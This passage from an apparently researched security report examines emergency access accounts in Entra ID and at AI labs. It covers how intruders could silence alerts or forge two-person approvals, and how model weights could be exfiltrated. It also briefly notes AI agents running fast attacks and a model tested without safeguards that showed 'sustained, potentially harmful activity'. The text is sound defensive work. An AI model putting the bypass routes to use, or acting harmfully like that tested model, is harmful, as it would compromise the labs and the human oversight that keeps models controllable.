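These figures make 25 minutes look barely adequate for an ordinary intrusion. A thief with an emergency account is already a Global Administrator, so the time from taking over an account to stealing data is a better comparison. According to Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior*, CrowdStrike saw this take less than five minutes in some phone-based scams in the first half of 2026.

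AI agents can do more than people in the same time. Columbus quotes a CrowdStrike executive's estimate that agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with dozens for a person. At that rate, an agent could issue 625 commands in 25 minutes. In July 2026, an agent carried out a complete attack on one of Amazon's decoy systems in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. CrowdStrike is moving away from measuring breakout time because it has become so short.

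These companies sell products for detecting intruders, and the shortest times are extreme cases. Rapid7, another security company, found that human operators still drove most of the attacks it tracked and that attackers were adopting AI agents more slowly than the technology allowed. But the company that holds the weights cannot count on facing a slower intruder, so it should assume that an intruder could create new accounts and change access rules before anyone responds.

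An alert is still worth having, because state intruders often stay for months. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that espionage groups went undetected for a median of 122 days in the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025. An alert after 25 minutes could prevent most of what such a group would otherwise do. Whether it could prevent the theft of model weights depends on how long the weights take to copy.

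### When the alarm stays silent

A broken alarm and an unused account look the same to a security team, because neither produces any alerts. DeJesus (2026) reported on Microsoft's forum in May that one category of Entra log appeared as enabled but delivered no records, while the other categories in the same export worked normally. A company in that position could believe for months that its monitoring was working.

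A regular test signal can expose this kind of failure. Because the sample rule also detects failed sign-ins, a staff member can enter an emergency account's name and a wrong password once a week, without opening the safe. The system that receives the alerts can record the expected alert and contact the security team only if it doesn't arrive. This tests only the path for interactive sign-ins, so the company needs separate tests for the other paths, such as adding a harmless account to a decoy version of the exclusion group.

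A rule can also miss a sign-in if the record arrives late. KQL Search's *Emergency Access Usage Alert* suggests running a query every five minutes over five minutes of data. If someone signs in at 2:02 and the record arrives at 2:08, the 2:05 query runs too early. The 2:10 query may miss it too, because it covers only events since 2:05. Elastic's *Entra ID High Risk User Sign-in Heuristic* runs every five minutes but looks back nine, which would catch this record but not one that arrived 15 minutes late. Some alerting services compensate for late records, but a company can also have its query look back an hour. This will produce some duplicate alerts, but they hardly matter for an account that nobody normally uses.

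During an outage, the alert may depend on the systems that have failed. Entra's logs may arrive late or not at all, and responders may be unable to read an emailed alert because they sign in to their email through Entra. Adding a text message helps if responders can't read email, but not if the logs are late or missing, because Azure Monitor sends both the email and the text. A second notification path should start from a separate copy of the logs and use a different messaging provider. Custodians should also phone the security team before they open the safe, so that the team knows about a legitimate sign-in even if no alert arrives.

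An intruder with the right privileges can switch off the alarm. A Security Administrator can edit the log export, and a Global Administrator can take control of the Azure subscription that holds the logs and alert rules. Under the 25-minute budget, an intruder who signs in with an emergency account has up to ten minutes to switch off the alarm before the first query finds the sign-in. An intruder who already controls a Security Administrator's account could stop the export before using the emergency account.

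The best protection is a copy of the logs outside the tenant. Google Cloud's *Collect Microsoft Entra ID sign-in logs* describes a setup in which Entra sends records to a queue in Azure and Google's security service collects them with a read-only key. An intruder in the tenant could stop new records from leaving but could not delete those that Google had already collected. This protection fails if administrators sign in to the outside store through Entra, because the intruder could then sign in the same way.

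The outside store should have its own alert rules, including one that triggers when records stop arriving. A company with hundreds of employees produces sign-in records throughout the working day, so a half-hour gap is suspicious. Nights and weekends may need a longer limit or a more frequent test signal.

A working alarm is less useful if the logs expire before anyone investigates, because investigators may find the alert but not how the intruder got in. According to Microsoft, Entra keeps activity logs for as little as seven days, depending on the licence, and premium customers can see the past 30 days. Kutscher warns that even 90 days is too short, because intruders using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM stayed in some networks for nearly 400 days. A company worried about state intruders should therefore keep its logs for well over a year. It needs logs from the whole tenant, since the intruder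 may have started from an ordinary account.

### Responding to an alert

Attic Security's *Emergency Access Account Used* tells responders to first ask the IT team whether someone used the account intentionally and whether there was a documented emergency. Staff may be tempted to skip this step and assume the alert came from a drill. Microsoft recommends telling the monitoring team about drills in advance, which prevents false alarms but also gives an intruder a convenient time to act.

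The notice should therefore list the account to be used, the custodians who will use it, their start and finish times, and the network address they will use. An alert that does not match the notice is not part of the drill. Even when an alert matches, a responder should phone a custodian, using a number from a printed list rather than one supplied in a message about the drill.

If nobody can account for the sign-in, responders should first disable the account and revoke its sessions. Some applications may still accept a token until it expires, often about an hour later, so the intruder may keep some access after the 25 minutes are up. Responders also have to look for new administrators, new application permissions and changed access rules, which can let the intruder back in, and reverse any unauthorised changes. They should then replace the account's credentials and find out how the intruder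 got them.

Disabling an emergency account by mistake during a real outage could lock the company out again. A company should therefore not disable the account automatically whenever someone signs in. It also should not disable the account because of failed sign-ins alone, since an intruder could then lock out the custodians by entering wrong passwords.

Muncaster quotes a consultant who advises organisations to know in advance who has the authority to contain an attack. For an emergency account, the plan might let the security officer on duty disable the account without further approval if no custodian has announced its use and none confirms it by phone. If a custodian does confirm the use, the officer would need a second named person, who is not using the account, to agree before disabling it.

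The officer also needs a way to carry out the decision. Disabling a Global Administrator requires another powerful account, and in a real lockout the second emergency account may be the only one that works, so its custodians must be reachable at the same time as the first account's. Keeping the accounts in a restricted management unit adds another step, which responders should practise before an incident.

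Responders should preserve the logs before investigating, and be careful about concluding that nothing happened. Microsoft (2026) warns that a search of Entra's logs can come back empty because the service is limiting requests, even if the same search worked earlier. The "last sign-in" date on a user's profile can be up to 24 hours out of date. *Microsoft 365/Azure AD audit logs and reports latency data* reports that in April 2022 Microsoft stopped publishing expected delays for its unified audit log, which covers activity across Microsoft 365, and now doesn't guarantee how soon records will appear. Responders can avoid some of these problems by searching the exported copy, but they should repeat the search a day later to pick up records that arrived late.

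## Testing, reviewing and auditing emergency access

Regular drills reveal faults in emergency access, such as a broken hardware key or a forgotten exclusion, before an outage does. If a company tests the account every 90 days, a fault that appears at a random time lasts 45 days on average before a drill reveals it. Monthly drills would cut that to about 15 days, but in each drill staff must take the credential out of the safe and open a session with full control of the tenant.

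Microsoft recommends a drill at least every 90 days, and also when IT staff leave or change jobs or the organisation's Entra subscriptions change. The Australian Signals Directorate's Information Security Manual instead calls for a test when an organisation first sets up emergency access, after any fundamental change to its IT infrastructure, and after each change of the account's credentials.

### A drill, step by step

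Before a drill, the company updates its list of authorised custodians and checks that the written procedure is current. The drill then runs in this order:

1. The organiser warns the monitoring staff, or deliberately does not.
2. The custodians fetch the credential from the safe, noting when they got the call and when they had the key in hand.
3. They sign in from the designated workstation.
4. They perform one administrative task and undo it.
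5. They confirm with the monitoring staff that the alarm arrived, and when.
6. They change the PIN, sign in once more with the new one, sign out and seal the key in a new bag.
7. They record who took part, how long each step took, what went wrong and who will fix it.

Microsoft tells organisations to warn the monitoring staff before a drill. An announced drill can test whether the key, the account and the alert work, but not whether a responder woken by an unexplained alert would act on it. To test that, a company could keep one drill a year secret from the responders. A senior security officer should still know about it, so they can call off the response before it disrupts other systems.

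The administrative task should be one that only a powerful administrator can do. For example, the custodians could give a disabled test account a minor administrator role and then remove the role. Creating a group is a poor test, because any member of an Entra tenant can do that by default. Assigning the role shows that the emergency account's own role is active. It also leaves records in the audit log, so the custodians can check that both the audit and sign-in records arrive. While signed in, they should also check that nobody has registered a personal phone or email address to the account for MFA or password resets.

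The extra sign-in at the end checks that the custodian wrote down the new PIN correctly. Without it, the company could seal a key that nobody can use and not find out for another three months.

Drills are easier than emergencies because the company's other systems are still working. During a drill, a custodian can look up the safe's combination in the password manager without noticing that the procedure depends on it. Google's engineers once had to open a safe with a power drill because its combination was stored in a password manager that had gone down. At least once a year, the custodians should do the drill without the company's chat, phone directory or password manager.

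### What a drill gives away

An intruder already in the network can learn a lot from a drill. Emails and calendar entries may reveal its date and the custodians' names, and the sign-in log shows which account they used and from which address. If the intruder has compromised the workstation used for the drill, the intruder gains a live Global Administrator session.

A company can make drills less predictable by treating 90 days as the maximum interval between them and sometimes holding one after 60 or 75. The organiser can warn the monitoring staff by phone on the day instead of by email the week before. When the drill ends, the custodians should revoke the account's sessions to limit the use of any token an intruder has copied. Somebody should then check everything the account did against the plan for the drill, just as they would review its activity after an emergency.

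### Reviewing each use

Microsoft recommends a review after every use of an emergency account. The reviewers decide whether the use was a drill, misuse, or a response to an emergency in which no administrator could use a regular account. They then check whether the person was authorized to do what they did.

Suppose Ben's rule requiring a company-managed device locks out every administrator on a Saturday night. Ana phones the security officer on duty and says she will use the emergency account to switch the rule off, and the officer writes this down. The logs should therefore show a sign-in from the designated workstation and a change to one rule. On Monday, Chloe, who was not involved, finds both records, but she also finds that the account added a credential to an application five minutes after changing the rule. Ana may have a good explanation, or somebody else may have been using her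 session. Chloe removes the credential until she knows which.

This check works only if somebody records the reason before the sign-in, because anyone can later make up a reason that fits the log. Chloe also needs records that Ana could not have altered, such as the officer's note, the safe's log and the copy of the sign-in records stored outside the tenant.

A use that reviewers attribute to a drill or an emergency may still be misuse, because an intruder can act during a drill or cause the outage that makes the emergency sign-in necessary.

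A more ordinary misuse is using the emergency account to save time. If Ana could have used her own account but did not want to wait an hour for approval, she was not in an emergency by Microsoft's definition. The company need not punish her, but it should find out why approval takes an hour, or she and her colleagues will do it again.

### How exceptions become routine

Many hospital record systems let staff override access limits by giving a reason, because nobody can predict whose records a doctor or nurse will need. Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), argues that in a crisis the availability of information takes precedence over privacy.

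In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) analysed the access logs of a hospital record system that relied heavily on such overrides. They judged that staff used the overrides too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. The log was so large, and many of the reasons staff gave were so uninformative, that auditing it for misuse was infeasible.

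Hystad's Norwegian master's thesis, *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (2014), includes figures credited to Rostad, probably from the same research. In one month at eight hospitals in central Norway, staff used a general exception for 17% of all record openings and a separate emergency override only 67 times.

Hystad gives the number of general exceptions as 54,096, which seems inconsistent with the other figures. In the thesis, the 67 emergency uses are 0.07% of the total, which implies a total of about 96,000. More than half of that would be general exceptions, not 17%. The 54,096 is most likely a number of patients. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves. If this is the same study, exceptions accounted for about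 one opening in six but affected roughly half of the patients.

Hystad also collected data from a hospital trust in southern Norway, ten months after it introduced a system meant to tie access to decisions about treatment. In August and September 2013, its staff used exceptions 33,577 times, only 180 of them in emergencies. The most common reason was internal control and quality assurance. Secretaries averaged about 20 exceptions each and senior doctors fewer than eight. Much of this was probably legitimate office work that the access rules did not provide for.

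Requiring a reason does not help much if people stop thinking about what they enter. Alassia, Benítez and colleagues studied 20.5 million record openings over a year at a hospital in Buenos Aires in *Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record*. About 15% required a reason. Staff typed their own reason more than a million times, and 52% of these entries were nonsense or abbreviations with no clear meaning. Over the year, staff increasingly chose "patient under my care" instead, which took only two clicks.

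A warning may deter some people. A hospital in Porto restricted reports containing genetic information to a small group of staff, and warned anyone else who tried to open one. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues (2013), in *Log analysis of human computer interactions regarding Break The Glass accesses*, found that people outside the group gave up on 45% of their attempts after the warning, though some may have closed the window and tried again. They still made 3,071 of the 3,638 successful openings (84%), the same share as before the hospital introduced the warning. When they typed a reason, they most often said that they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test, so the hospital had probably defined the authorised group too narrowly.

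Reviewing access afterwards has not made up for granting it too loosely. Hystad describes a pilot at Oslo University Hospital in which software searched 7.3 million record openings for unusual patterns, and the hospital followed up 29 as possible snooping. Yet in two Norwegian surveys, between 13.6% and 17.6% of users admitted reading confidential information without a professional reason, so the software may have missed a great deal. Riksrevisjonen, Norway's national auditor, found that the four hospital trusts it examined did not systematically follow up staff access to records. In two of them, staff had borrowed each other's passwords.

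*Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on locked, automated medicine cabinets in hospitals, describes the same habit among nurses who use the emergency override for non-urgent medicines and so skip the pharmacist's check. Possible causes include queues at the cabinet and confusion about which overrides the hospital allows. One remedy was to get prescriptions written on time, so that nurses needed the override less.

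### Permit now, check afterwards

The principle behind these overrides dates from 1999, when Povey called it optimistic access control in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*. Povey presented it the following month in a workshop paper, "Optimistic security: a new access control paradigm" (listed in dblp's *NSPW 1999*). Povey's example is an employee who arrives early to print an urgent proposal and finds the printer settings wrong and the administrator absent. Most systems would stop the employee from changing the settings, but an optimistic system allows the change, records it and lets the administrator reverse it later.

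The system Povey proposed would still block clearly dangerous actions, and would allow a questionable one only if there was a tested way to undo it. The approach assumes that most users are trustworthy, that they rarely need to exceed their normal rights, and that an administrator can repair any damage.

Povey suggested health care as a good fit for his method because the work is collaborative and urgent. In practice, hospital staff constantly needed exceptions. The method can restore a file that someone has changed, but it cannot undo a disclosure or take back a copy. Alassia and colleagues point out that a breach of patient confidentiality is permanent.

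The same limit applies to emergency accounts. A reviewer can reverse a custodian's change to an access rule the next day, but if someone uses the account to copy model weights, the reviewer can only establish what they took. Allowing access first and reviewing it afterwards is therefore a reasonable way to control emergency repairs but a poor way to control access to the weights.

A company with two emergency accounts expects about eight drills a year, so one person can review every use in full, which no hospital can do with hundreds of thousands of overrides a month. Refusing access is also less dangerous at the company, because locking out an administrator usually causes downtime, while locking out a doctor may cause a death. But a single misuse can do far more damage at the company, because an emergency account opens the whole tenant, while a hospital override typically opens one patient's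 record.

Hospital researchers are trying to limit what each override reveals, as well as how often overrides are used. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (Muslim and Grégoire, 2026) proposes using readings such as heart rate and blood pressure to decide which parts of a record an emergency doctor can see. In simulations, this design withheld most irrelevant entries and kept the essential ones.

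The hospital evidence is most relevant to the other exceptions that a company grants, such as temporary administrator rights or a way around a slow approval. As in hospitals, these can multiply because the normal process doesn't fit the work. A company can watch for this by counting the exceptions granted for each reason every quarter. If the same reason keeps coming up, the company should change its normal rules to cover that case.

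### Cloudflare widens its emergency routes

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, recently concluded that it had given emergency access to too few people, although most advice is to limit that access to a few.

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare's network had serious failures for about two hours and ten minutes. On 5 December it failed again for about 25 minutes, affecting 28% of the applications behind it. The company's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that both outages began when it sent a configuration change to its data centres worldwide at once. The November change was an automatic update to bot-detection software, and the December change was part of an effort to protect customers from a newly discovered software flaw.

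Both repairs took longer than they should have because Cloudflare's security systems kept staff from the tools they needed. The company protects its internal tools with its own products, so a network failure can also lock staff out of the tools for repairing it. Customers had a similar problem in November. The login page for Cloudflare's dashboard used the company's test for telling people from bots, and when that test failed, customers who were not already signed in could not log in to change their settings.

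At Cloudflare, "break glass" means a procedure that lets certain people raise their own privileges in an emergency, not an account kept in a safe. Before the outages, only "a handful of people" could use these procedures, which covered only some of the tools. According to Cloudflare, it then audited the tools staff need to see, diagnose and change its systems, and built backup authorisation routes for 18 key services. It tested the routes with small teams, and on 7 April 2026 held a drill across its engineering department with more than 200 people.

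The argument for giving more people emergency access is that the few who hold it may be asleep or may not understand the broken system. An engineer who has practised with an emergency tool will also be quicker than one reading the instructions for the first time. Minutes matter to Cloudflare because its customers' websites go down when its network does.

Cloudflare does not discuss the security drawbacks of having 18 backup routes. Each is a way around the main access controls, so the company has to patch it, monitor it and remove people from it when they leave. The risk also grows with the number of people who can open a route. Suppose, as in the earlier example of custodians, that an intruder has a 2% chance of compromising each person, independently of the others. If any one of five people can open a route, the intruder has a 9.6% chance of getting in. With 200 people, the chance is 98%.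 Cloudflare has not said how many people can now use the routes or whether those people need approval, and not everyone in the drill necessarily has access, so its actual risk may be much lower.

A company can get some of the benefit with fewer drawbacks by giving many engineers narrow emergency rights, such as restarting one service, and letting only a few custodians change who has access. It can also reduce the need for emergency access by releasing changes gradually and reversing them automatically if something goes wrong, as Cloudflare now does for most configuration changes. Cloudflare believes its improvements would have prevented both outages.

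### A checklist for an outside assessor

Official requirements cover different parts of emergency access. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires organisations that hold electronic health records to have a procedure for obtaining them in an emergency. Control AC-3(10) in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, describes an audited override of automatic access rules, for use by roles and under conditions that the organisation specifies. Australia's Information Security Manual has the most detailed requirements for break-glass accounts, including when to use them, change their credentials and test them.

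The most informative test is for an assessor to choose a custodian and a site at random and ask for a drill that day. Policy documents alone are not enough, because a company can have an excellent procedure that nobody has ever followed. Several years of drill records without a single fault suggest that someone has been filling in the form without opening the safe. The assessor can check this by comparing the records with the sign-in log.

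| What to check | Basis | Evidence that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| A written emergency procedure exists and people can reach it in an outage | HIPAA, Australian manual | A custodian produces a current copy without using the company's network |
| The company has defined who may use emergency access and when | NIST | A list of conditions and roles that matches the people who can actually open the safe |
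| Staff use the accounts only when normal sign-in is impossible, and only for authorised tasks | Australian manual | A year of sign-in records, exported while the assessor watches, with a drill or incident report for each one |
| A central log records every use, and someone reviews it | NIST, Australian manual, Microsoft | A failed sign-in made in front of the assessor sets off the alarm, and someone other than the user has signed each review |
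| Custodians change the credentials after anyone else has had access to them | Australian manual | Entries in the safe's log that match the bag numbers and the dates of PIN changes or new keys |
| The company tests the accounts at least every 90 days and after relevant changes | Microsoft, Australian manual | Drill records that match the sign-in log and include faults and repairs |
| Exceptions stay rare | Hospital studies | A quarterly count by reason, with a change to the normal rules wherever a reason keeps recurring |

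To complete the checklist, the assessor has to learn where the safes are, who the custodians are and how the alarm works, all of which would be useful to a state intruder. The assessor should therefore inspect the evidence on site and leave it there, and the written findings should not name the accounts, people or places.

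## Deciding which emergencies justify reaching systems that hold model weights

The emergency accounts described so far repair a company's identity platform. An AI lab also has to keep the computers that train and serve its models running. A single account that reaches everything, including the weights, could prepare the lab for every failure. RAND (2024), a research organisation that interviewed 32 security and AI experts about protecting weights, was particularly worried about this kind of access. Some of the experts said that even in systems with several layers of defence, a few people may have "break glass" access to all the encryption keys, for emergencies or for legal and administrative work. Such access bypasses many of the defences, and some of the departments that hold it know little about technology.

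A safer approach is to list the emergencies first and work out, for each one, what someone must be able to do, how long the lab can wait, and whether anyone must be able to read the weights. Reading the weights here means getting them in a form that a person could copy and run elsewhere. A server that loads the weights to answer customers' questions doesn't give anyone such a copy. A technician can restart that server, or move an encrypted weights file to another machine, without being able to read the weights.

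### Eight emergencies

The waiting times below are rough judgements, and each lab would need to set its own.

| Emergency | What someone must be able to do | How long it can wait | Must anyone read the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The identity platform is down | Sign in to it and repair a rule or appoint an administrator | Minutes to hours, since models already running usually carry on | No |
| The service that holds encryption keys is down | Restart it, or restore its keys from backup hardware | Hours, if running servers keep their keys in memory | No |
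| A training run is failing | Stop it, replace faulty machines and restart from the last saved point | Hours to a day | Sometimes, to diagnose a fault in the model itself |
| Customers cannot use the model | Restart servers, redirect traffic or return to an earlier version of the software | Minutes | No |
| Staff suspect an intruder | Cut connections, disable accounts and preserve logs | Minutes | No |
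| A model must be stopped at once | Halt its jobs, cancel its credentials or cut the power | Seconds to minutes | No |
| The only working copy of the weights is lost | Copy an encrypted backup to new machines and let them decrypt it | Days | No |
| Staff suspect that someone has altered the weights | Stop using them and compare them with a trusted copy | Days, once the model is off | Sometimes, to find out what the change does |

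Six of the eight emergencies do not require anyone to read the weights, and the other two can usually wait for normal approval.

The most urgent emergencies also need the least dangerous powers, such as the ability to halt a model. Someone who can only halt a model may cause an expensive outage but cannot take the weights, so a lab can give this power to more people and require less approval for it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own report, says that the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and its normal safeguards removed, and reported "sustained, potentially harmful activity". Whoever supervises such a test must be able to stop it, but doesn't need a copy of the model to do so.

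Many intrusions can also be contained without access to weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model, and had used models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the flaw had been exploitable for several weeks, but Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, and nobody took any weights. Cancelling a key and fixing a flaw do not require access to weights.

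A stalled training run rarely justifies letting one engineer bypass the controls, because waiting for a second approver probably costs little compared with the run itself. Suppose an idle cluster costs $100,000 an hour, a figure invented for illustration, and the lab waits eight hours for approval. It loses $800,000, or about 0.4% of the nearly $200 million that Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost to train.

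### Where the claim depends on preparation

If a lab has not prepared, the quickest repair may require readable weights. RAND points out that many tools for debugging models and studying how they work give users full access to the weights. When a training run fails overnight, an engineer who has only those tools will ask for that access, and the request will be hard to refuse.

RAND describes several alternatives. Engineers can use a small set of approved functions that run the model and return results without revealing the weights. They can run their own code on a machine that limits how much data comes out. Or they can examine the weights freely on an isolated network, in a room where nobody may bring electronic devices in or out. The last arrangement would also suit investigating whether someone had tampered with a model, because investigators could read the weights but would struggle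 to leave with them.

If the custodians bring the key service back by restoring a master key by hand, anyone who copies that key and also gets the encrypted files can read the weights. The people who can restore keys should therefore not be able to download the encrypted files.

Many organisations would keep a recovery key in case they lost every other key to an encrypted backup. RAND's strictest recommendations forbid one, so a lab that loses its keys loses the data forever. This is a severe rule for a file as expensive as a model. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, and newer models may cost far more. However, a lab can retrain a lost model but cannot recall a stolen one. It can reduce the risk of loss by keeping several copies under separate keys, though each copy is another target and needs the same protection as the first.

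An intruder may also create the emergency. RAND warns that attackers could disrupt a critical service in the hope that staff will bypass defences to repair it, for example by connecting debugging equipment to an isolated system. If the only way to fix an outage seems to be opening access to the weights, the lab should consider whether somebody caused the outage to get that access.

### From the office tenant to the weights

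Someone who steals one of a lab's office emergency accounts may be able to reach the model weights indirectly. A lab might overlook this risk because a Global Administrator has no default access to servers or storage.

The route to the weights is shortest when the lab keeps them in Azure under the same tenant. The thief can then take over the Azure subscriptions and their storage, as Storm-0501 did. Encryption helps only if the thief cannot also get the keys, and an owner of the subscriptions can usually grant themselves permission to use keys kept in a vault under them.

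Keeping the weights in another cloud may not help, because companies often let staff sign in to other clouds, code repositories and build systems through their office identity platform. A build system turns source code into the software that servers run. A thief who signs in to it as an engineer could try to change the program that loads the weights. If that worked, the servers would run the thief's code with their own legitimate access. RAND recommends that at least two people approve any change to such code, and that nobody be able to force a change through.

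Requiring two people offers less protection if both accounts belong to a tenant that the thief controls. Suppose Dana can request access to the weights and Eli can approve it, and both sign in with hardware keys. A thief with Global Administrator rights can issue a Temporary Access Pass for each account, use the passes to register new keys, then make the request as Dana and approve it as Eli. In the log, it will look as if two employees followed the procedure. The thief could also use the company's device management service to install software on Dana's laptop and wait for her to make a genuine request.

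These routes exist only in labs where the systems that hold weights trust the office tenant. A lab can remove that trust by giving those systems separate accounts and administrators. Until it has done so and tested the result, its office emergency accounts belong in the threat model for the weights. RAND recommends that highly secured labs have a team try to smuggle data out, starting from the server that holds the weights. A lab could run a similar exercise in which the team starts with an office emergency account and tries to reach the systems that hold the weights.

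The lab's cloud provider also has powerful accounts. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI company's weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. Its accusation against Anthropic is disputed, but the general point is sound unless the lab's encryption also keeps the provider out.

A thief in the office tenant can also steal valuable research without reaching the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work to the techniques and know-how behind AI models, which are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. An important idea may fit in a description short enough to get past a limit on outbound data that would stop someone copying a huge file of weights. An emergency account that can open staff email and documents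 is therefore a direct threat to a lab's research, even if every route to the weights is closed.

### RAND's five levels

How much protection a lab needs depends on who might attack it. RAND's 2024 report introduced a scale with five categories of attacker and five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each intended to stop the corresponding category. AI companies and standards writers now use this scale.

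| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, with up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person for several weeks, with up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals for several months, with up to $1 million, or an insider with fewer resources but existing access |
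| SL4 | Leading state groups on standard operations | 100 specialists for a year, with up to $10 million and state support |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists for years, with up to $1 billion and state support |

RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights and asked experts how feasible each would be for each category of attacker. It then assigned each defence to the security level (SL) where it would first be needed. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

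RAND's higher security levels are hard to reconcile with an ordinary emergency account. From SL3 upwards, nobody should have persistent access to the weights, whereas an Entra emergency account is useful because its role is permanently active. RAND also suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with restricted output, 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. Emergency custodians with any of these powers would count towards the limits. Some experts wanted far fewer people, in the low tens, while others considered such cuts unnecessary or impractical.

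At SL4, at least 24 hours should pass between the proposal and approval of any change to the code that controls access to the weights. Customers will not wait a day for a model to come back, so staff need a way to end an outage without changing that code, such as returning to a version that has already passed review. At SL5, staff must not break the security rules even during an outage.

### The draft standard for SL5

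The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, is trying to turn RAND's highest security level into something labs can build by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former head of security at Google DeepMind, though the people listed do not necessarily endorse the whole document.

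The draft is more specific than RAND's report about how to build a protected system. It proposes a network with no outside connections, containing enclaves that hold the weights and limit how fast data can leave. Two people must authorise any critical operation on the weights. The draft also bans interactive coding inside the enclaves and allows only tested and signed code to run there, so an engineer could not write and run a quick diagnostic program when training fails. The lab would need to have approved suitable tools beforehand or accept the delay.

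The draft contains no controls for emergency access or for recovering from an outage. Its closest guidance is a caution from NIST's catalogue that organisations should consider the risks of dual authorisation when public or environmental safety requires an immediate response. The need to stop a model at once could be such a case, which is a good reason to treat stopping a model differently from copying one.

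This gap may be temporary, because the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, and Thiergart and colleagues plan to add controls from existing government standards. They also list availability among their goals, alongside secrecy and protection from tampering. One of their open questions is how to provide backups for encryption devices that block all traffic when they fail. Without a backup, such a failure keeps intruders out but may cause an outage.

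### What Anthropic says about access to weights

In May 2025, Anthropic said that an employee who needs access to model weights must sign in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The access then expires automatically. The company had also begun to limit how much data could leave the systems that hold weights, but called these limits preliminary.

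The description of this approval process does not mention emergency access or explain what happens if no approver is available. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic has no emergency procedure, since a lab has good reasons not to publish one. The same document lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as future work, so some exceptions existed, but it does not specify whether any were for emergencies.

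Anthropic designed these controls mainly for attackers less capable than a determined state. The 2025 standard excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, as well as "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. It would therefore exclude a custodian of emergency access to those systems. It would still cover the custodian of an office emergency account as a "basic" insider, even though that person could be just as dangerous if the account offered an indirect route to the weights.

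Anthropic has since rewritten its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July. According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the rewritten policy requires protection against insider threats and refers to RAND's SL4. It also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive. A lab that follows this recommendation cannot let its chief executive open the weights alone, even in an emergency.

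## Building emergency access that cannot be used to take the weights

Most emergencies an AI lab must prepare for do not require anyone to read the weights, so the lab can exclude that ability from its emergency access. Choosing roles carefully is not enough to achieve this, because the lab should assume that an intruder may already control its office tenant, may have stolen an emergency credential or recruited a custodian, and may deliberately cause an outage.

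The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues supplies many of the parts this design needs, starting with weight enclaves, the isolated networks that hold the weights. It confines each enclave to one building and allows no network connection between enclaves. The draft does not specify emergency access, so a lab would have to add the emergency roles itself.

### An identity system for the enclave alone

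The enclave needs its own accounts, administrators and hardware keys, none of which should depend on the office tenant. A thief who controls Dana's and Eli's office accounts can then no longer use one to approve the other's request, because neither account works in the enclave.

Dana also needs a workstation used only for the enclave, because separate accounts are not enough if the office still manages the machines they are used on. According to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, only devices that the company has approved and manages can sign in to systems containing weights, and sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved networks even if the credentials are valid. A thief who can edit the lists of approved devices and networks can get around these controls, so the lab should keep those lists out of the office tenant too.

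Administrators can get locked out of the new identity system, as with any other, so it needs two emergency accounts of its own, with hardware keys in safes and a permanently active role. But an administrator who controls every account can normally grant themselves access to anything, including the weights, and a second identity system with that flaw would be little safer than the first.

The lab can avoid this by giving the decryption key only to AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models. Under the SL5 draft, each accelerator can prove cryptographically which chip it is and what firmware it runs. The service that holds the key can require this proof and refuse all other requests, so no account could obtain the key, even one created by an identity administrator. The accelerator decrypts the weights internally and stops the surrounding server from reading them, even if an intruder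 has full control of that server.

Current chips do not fully support this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depend on a protected area of the server's main processor to isolate their memory, and commercial chip makers do not try to defend against physical attacks. New hardware protections take years to develop. Until they arrive, some administrators may still be able to reach readable weights, and the lab has to rely more on its other defences.

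### Powers to stop, isolate and restore

The lab can divide its emergency powers into four roles, none of which can read the weights.

| Role | What it can do | Who must act | Worst likely misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Halt a model's jobs or cut the power | One person | An expensive outage |
| Isolate | Close connections and disable accounts | One person | An outage that also locks out colleagues |
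| Restore | Restart services, return to an approved earlier version, or load an encrypted backup | One operator and two approvers | The return of a version with a known flaw |
| Repair sign-in | Replace lost keys and appoint operators | Custodians from two separate safes | The appointment of a dishonest operator |

This division addresses the warning in NIST's catalogue about requiring two people when safety depends on an immediate response. Stopping a model may be that urgent, so one person can do it. Restarting it is less urgent, so it requires the Restore role and its approvals.

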